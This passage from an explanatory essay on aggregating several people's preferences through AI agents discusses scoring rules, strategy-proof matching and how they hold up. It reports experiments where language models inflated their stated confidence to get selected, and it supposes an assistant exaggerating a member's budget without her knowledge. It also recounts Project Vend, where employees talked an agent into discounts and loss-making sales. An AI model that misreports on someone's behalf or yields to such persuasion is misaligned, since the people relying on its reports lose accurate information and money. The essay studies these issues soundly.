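The designer can remove the incentive to misreport by deducting the exact value of selection from each selected agent's payment, which leaves only the score to maximise. Zhou and colleagues tested this with models that had a tool for calculating the expected payoff of each possible report, though the model still chose which one to submit. With the deduction, reports differed from the original confidence by only 0.007 on average, and 2% crossed the cutoff. When a Clarke charge was added, like the one Petra paid for getting Birch, the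 average difference was 0.014 and under 1% crossed. With the scoring rule alone, 75% crossed, compared with 52% without the tool. The tool therefore seems to have increased exaggeration under the faulty rule, even though it made the models nearly honest once the rule was corrected.

The repair depends on knowing what selection is worth. In a simulation in which software chose the best report for each agent, a 5% error in that figure meant that the deduction alone picked the right pair in the right order on only about 15% of tasks. Adding the Clarke charge raised this to 46.5%. The cooperative's agent would have to estimate how much getting Cole is worth to Ruth, which it can't observe. Scoring a report also requires an answer that somebody can check later. People can check whether a search result was relevant, but nothing that happens after the renovation will reveal whether Ruth's reported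 10 for Cole was true.

These models had no interests of their own that the experiment could identify. The prompt gave them a payoff, and they may have raised their stated confidence only because they were following instructions. The difference between self-interest and following instructions may not matter much to an agent's designer, because a member could give her own software the same kind of instruction.

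### Models that report honestly

By contrast, language models acting for applicants in matching markets ranked their options honestly substantially more often than people did in comparable experiments. Hoshino and colleagues tested the models in markets for jobs, high schools and nurseries, and found this difference under deferred acceptance and a modified version of it. As with people, the models weren't always more honest under rules that never reward a false ranking. *Top trading cycles*, which lets applicants swap the places where they have priority, is such a rule, but it didn't always bring more honest reports than modified deferred acceptance, which sometimes rewards a false ranking.

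The two studies differ in how hard a profitable lie is to find. An agent that gains from being selected only has to state a higher number, but to profit from a false ranking under modified deferred acceptance, it would need to know much more about the others' preferences and how the rule would treat them. Puppe and Rollmann's participants behaved similarly, exaggerating freely under the mean rule but missing the profitable lie that the scaled medians allowed. Agents may still learn the harder lies, because the small neural networks described earlier learned to lie under most voting rules after enough practice.

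If members of the cooperative let language models fill in their forms, the models might therefore rank the contractors honestly but inflate the budget figures. A member might never learn that her assistant had exaggerated for her. Neither study tested this, because the models weren't acting for real people and the researchers supplied all the preferences and payoffs.

### Cases from deployed agents

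I know of no documented case in which users misreported their preferences to a deployed agent that was combining several people's preferences into one decision. This isn't strong evidence that it doesn't happen, because few agents do this job yet and a successful false report looks just like a true one.

The cases people cite usually involve something other than strategic misreporting. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic describes how its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked the agent into handing out many discount codes, and it gave some goods away. One employee lightheartedly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal. Others then ordered metal cubes too, and the agent ended up selling them for less than it had paid.

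The request for the cube comes closest to a preference report, since the employee gave up nothing by making it and it changed what the agent bought. But it seems to have been a joke, like many of the messages to Tay, rather than an attempt to steer the stock towards something the employee secretly wanted more. Employees got the discounts through persuasion. An employee who asks for a lower price and gets it hasn't misreported anything, because she really does want to pay less. A strategy-proof rule doesn't protect against persuasion, because it works only if the agent applies it whatever anyone says. If Ruth can talk the cooperative's agent into making an exception for her, she doesn't need to lie about which contractor she prefers.
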